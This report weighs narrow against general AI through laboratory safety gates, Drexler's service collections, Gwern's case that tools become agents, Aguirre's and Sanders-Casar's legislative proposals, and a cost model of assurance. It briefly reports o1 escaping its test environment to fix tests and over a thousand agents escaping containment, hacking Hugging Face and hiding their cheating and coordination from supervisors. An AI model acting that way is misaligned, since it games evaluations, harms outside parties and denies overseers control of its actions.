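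In one case that *Safe-SDL* describes, the model planned to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300°C, the safety program rejected the plan, and the model proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. But the paper relies on other groups' systems and leaves its own deployment results to future versions. In October 2026, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues) still called Safe-SDL a "proposed" safety gate and said that systematic hardware and safety validation had not been completed.

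Yang and colleagues tested their checks in a simulated laboratory. With the best checks, written by a fine-tuned model, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8%, compared with 39.5% for checks the same model wrote before fine-tuning. Both figures were measured with checks in place, so the difference shows the benefit of better checks, not the benefit of having checks at all. A rate of 23.8% is still far too high for a real laboratory with people in it.

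A simpler barrier works like the airline's list of tools. In *PUDA* (2026), a system for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment, an agent can choose a named command and set its parameters, but only code that people have reviewed can move the hardware. The agent can't rewrite that code during an experiment. It could still request too much heat with a valid command, so somebody has to set a safe maximum for each instrument.

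## The economic argument over narrow and general AI

An airline that confines a general language model to bookings leaves most of the model's abilities unused. This makes economic sense only while it costs less than the alternatives, such as training a model for bookings alone. Writers on AI argued about these costs before such models were common. Some expected many limited systems to supply everything people want from AI, while others expected competition to favour systems that act and learn for themselves.

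### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the case for limited systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes a growing collection of AI services, in which one translates, another designs spacecraft, and others test or criticise the results. The collection can become as general as any single agent because one of its services is developing new services. Many people had assumed instead that the search for more useful AI had to end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they pictured as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

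No single service needs every ability. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to drive a car. When customers want something new, a developer can build the missing ability separately and deliver a finished, stable product.

Drexler also argues that engineers with software good enough to build a self-improving agent could first use it to speed up their ordinary research. He sees no practical reason to seal the software inside an opaque agent, because engineers prefer parts that they can test and reuse. The agent wouldn't be simpler either, since it would need all the abilities of the services and some way of coordinating them.

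Drexler thinks competition should also keep each service to its task, because computing time spent on anything else is wasted. An optimised component would have no spare computing time to use on planning world domination.

Mines and warehouses have developed much as Drexler describes, with owners adding one specialised machine after another, but language models have not. The airline's model keeps its unused abilities because removing them would cost more than leaving them in. Drexler's argument partly allows for this. His translation system could know chemistry and history as long as it used them only to translate, so a "service" may have broad knowledge and a narrow job. But something other than a lack of ability then has to keep the system to that job.

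### Why tools become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that limited systems will lose to more autonomous ones. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and lets a person decide whether to take it.

Gwern argues that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human check takes half the time of each trade at a high-frequency trading firm, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

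The essay also argues that systems learn better if they can act. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a chemical spoils, to within a thousandth of the possible range. With results from randomly chosen temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 experiments. If it can choose each temperature and halve the remaining range every time, it needs about ten. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by imitating human games and superhuman level by playing against itself.

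Gwern also calls it trivial to prove that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because the agent can always choose not to act. As Gwern acknowledges, this holds only if the agent has learned when to hold back, and the airline agents that Im tested did not always do so. The proof also leaves out the cost of showing that an agent will hold back, which a tool's owner doesn't have to pay.

Even if Gwern is right about all of this, his argument supports autonomy and has little bearing on how many jobs a system should do. A haul truck already drives without a person approving each turn, and AlphaGo chose its own moves but played only Go. Drexler also accepts agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. He expects people to hand over quick, tactical decisions but keep strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed.

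They disagree about how long people will stay involved. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo made its cars request human confirmation less often, which fits Gwern's prediction. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

Developers who want to build a tool may end up with an agent. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. In one example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Customers also want agents, so laboratories have a business reason to build them. However, the supplement's examples come from general models and don't show that a program trained only to steer a truck would start to pursue wider goals.

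### When services act together

A collection of limited services might still behave like one agent, and Drexler calls for more research on how to avoid this. He thinks collusion is fragile, because developers can have independently built systems with different tasks check one another.

An incident that Senator Bernie Sanders cited in September 2026 shows the risk of relying on numbers alone. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

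The agents all came from one company and shared an assignment, so this did not test Drexler's independent services. The cheapest way to build his collection is to run the planner, critic and monitor on one general model instead of paying for three, but they may then share the same blind spots, which weakens one of his main reasons for trusting the collection.

Drexler also admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good development services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He thinks people will probably build AGI unless someone actively prevents it. His economic argument is that nobody needs such an agent, which doesn't show that nobody will build one.

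### Laws that would stop short of general AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers the combination of all three the most dangerous. He proposes strict liability for developers of systems that are high in all three, who would have to pay for any harm the systems caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

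Aguirre would also cap the computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ a second. He acknowledges that better algorithms could make such caps obsolete. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, matching a model at the cap would take a tenth of the computation after two and a half years and a hundredth after five.

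Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little", although he counts the delay of some medical advances as a real loss. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, supports his case because it used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. But GPT-4 soon beat BloombergGPT, a specialist finance model. Aguirre suggests a compromise in which developers spend half of a model's computation on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks.

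Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a more drastic bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The government would also have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

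The bill defines "superintelligence" more broadly than the usual meaning of AI far beyond human ability. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

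This table gives a reading of what each proposal would still permit.

| System | Aguirre's plan | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless haul truck or robotaxi | Legal under existing rules | Probably legal |
| Narrow model with expert knowledge of viruses | Legal, with closer regulation | Illegal if it can help design biological weapons |
| General model confined to airline bookings | Legal within the caps, with lighter liability if the developer shows it is controllable | Depends on what the underlying model can do |
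| General, autonomous agent at expert level | Needs a licence and strong safety guarantees | Illegal |

The airline's model is the hardest case. Anyone who controls its instructions can give it another job by rewriting them, which seems to count as an easy modification. If so, the bill would accept a model that is limited by its abilities but not one that is limited by rules, whereas Aguirre would let the developer argue that the controls are good enough. Drexler's approach would permit more than either proposal, including superintelligent services, and Gwern's essay proposes no ban.

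Critics of the bill object mainly to its breadth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), written before the full text was out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a new agency and is open to a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and, like the bills on automated driving, will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it doesn't.

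### When a general system is cheaper

Limits on general AI would be much easier to maintain if companies had little to gain from breaking them. The following model illustrates how that gain depends on costs, using made-up numbers in millions of dollars.

Suppose a company wants to automate several domains. For each one, a specialist system costs F to develop and A to assure. A general system costs G to develop once, and then a to adapt and B to assure in each domain. For N domains, the specialists cost N(F + A), and the general system costs G + N(a + B). The general system is cheaper when

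N > G / (F + A − a − B).

If the bracketed term is zero or negative, the general system never catches up on cost, because adding each new domain to it costs at least as much as a new specialist would.

With G = 500, F = 40, A = 20, a = 5 and B = 30, the general system saves 25 per domain, so it breaks even at 500/25 = 20 domains. If its assurance costs 60 per domain, it never breaks even.

| Domains | Specialists | General system, B = 30 | General system, B = 60 |
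|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 850 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 1,900 | 3,100 |

Assurance costs can matter more than development costs. Doubling the development cost, G, only doubles the threshold, from 20 to 40 domains. With G at its original value, raising the general system's assurance cost per domain, B, from 30 to 54 moves the threshold to 500 domains, and at 55 no number of domains is enough. B could be higher than A because assessors have to consider everything else the general system might do, or lower if evidence from one domain can be reused in the next.

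Updates can make a general system even more expensive. Changing a system that works in 40 domains could cast doubt on up to $1.2 billion of assurance work, while changing one specialist system affects only $20 million.

A barrier can lower the cost of assurance again. If the inspector only has to check a fence, assuring the general system might cost 20 per domain, the same as assuring a specialist. The general system would then be cheaper than specialists from the fifteenth domain onwards, which favours using a general model for a narrow job, behind a barrier.

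The model also assumes that one company pays for everything. An airline that rents a language model pays only a small share of G through its fees, so the general system may be cheaper even in the airline's first domain. This probably explains much of why general language models are used for so many narrow jobs.

### What pushes companies towards general systems

Drexler, Gwern and Aguirre argue from examples and engineering practice, and don't measure the economic pressures separately. The cases from mines, warehouses and roads give some evidence on each pressure, but none is a controlled comparison.

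G represents the pressure from shared development costs. There is some direct evidence for it in robotics, where training one model on many tasks took fewer steps than training a separate model for each. Drexler mentions the criticism that separate services would cost too much to develop, and replies that developers build broad systems by combining parts they already have. In the model, if reusing parts cut F from 40 to 15, the general system would never be cheaper, even with B at 30. A company can also spread development costs by doing the same job in more places. Waymo, for example, needs more cities to pay for its engineers, but its cars still only need to drive.

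Companies may also want general systems because they could handle rare cases better. Gwern warns that a system trained on routine data may fail badly outside it, and Aguirre notes that even self-driving cars need extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable. Toyota's simulations partly support this, because its fine-tuned general model had a bigger advantage over specialists when conditions changed. If rare cases cost each specialist an extra 30 in lost business, the general system would again break even at 20 domains with B at 60.

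A person can often handle rare cases more cheaply than a machine can. Amazon's Vulcan arm leaves about a quarter of items to workers, and an airline's automated assistant can transfer a customer to a person. The pressure to build a machine that handles rare cases itself is stronger for freeway driving, where a car may not be able to wait for help.

Some customers would rather deal with one supplier than connect machines from several, but that doesn't require one general machine. Drexler's collection of services includes one that coordinates the others and gives the customer a single point of contact. The Roy Hill mine did something similar when it put Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks under one control system. GXO uses Agility's humanoids and plans to add Apptronik's, so it doesn't seem to insist on one supplier. These are only two customers, and businesses that buy office software may prefer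 a single supplier.

Rivalry between companies or countries can override the cost comparison. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A government that believes this won't choose between narrow and general systems by counting domains. A company in a race may also cut its spending on assurance. If a general system needs 60 of assurance per domain and the company spends only 30, the system looks cheaper than narrow ones beyond 20 domains, while the public bears the extra risk. Casar says some people in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, which suggests that they either take the rivalry seriously or find it a convenient argument.

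Competition doesn't always favour generality, though. EACON and CiDi compete by selling driverless mine trucks, and EACON's cabless truck is more specialised than earlier ones.

### What pushes back

Liability favours narrow systems if courts or legislators make it more expensive for general ones. In the model with B at 30, an extra 25 per domain in expected damages for the general system would eliminate its advantage. Aguirre hopes strict liability will have this effect, but his scheme is only a proposal. The Key Largo verdict against Tesla concerned a narrow system that a driver had used outside its declared domain. Ordinary liability can therefore penalise a company for enforcing a limit poorly without necessarily giving narrow designs an advantage over general ones.

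Insurers may be more comfortable with narrow machines because they can compare them with humans doing the same job. Swiss Re and Waymo could compare injury claims because the cars were doing the same job as human drivers. A robot with 50 jobs would spread the same amount of experience across all of them, leaving a much smaller record for each. It is still unclear whether insurers charge more for general machines, or whether the difference would be large enough to affect what companies buy.

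If a regulator's certification tests add 10 to both A and B, every system becomes more expensive but the threshold stays at 20 domains. Certification therefore protects specialists only when a general system is harder to certify. That may be true of a learned system with many possible uses, since Khlaaf argues that developers should assess each application separately. A fixed charge per application also hurts small specialist companies, because they have fewer sales to spread it over.

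An owner who controls the site can make specialists cheaper by simplifying the job. Kiva's robots follow a grid laid out for them, and a mine can regrade a road that is hard for its trucks to drive on. If such changes cut F from 40 to 20, the general system would need 100 domains to break even instead of 20. But a fence or a flat floor can also help a general robot such as Digit, so site control favors specialists only to the extent that it helps them more.

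Waymo has no such control over a city's streets, so it has to pay for software that copes with them as they are.
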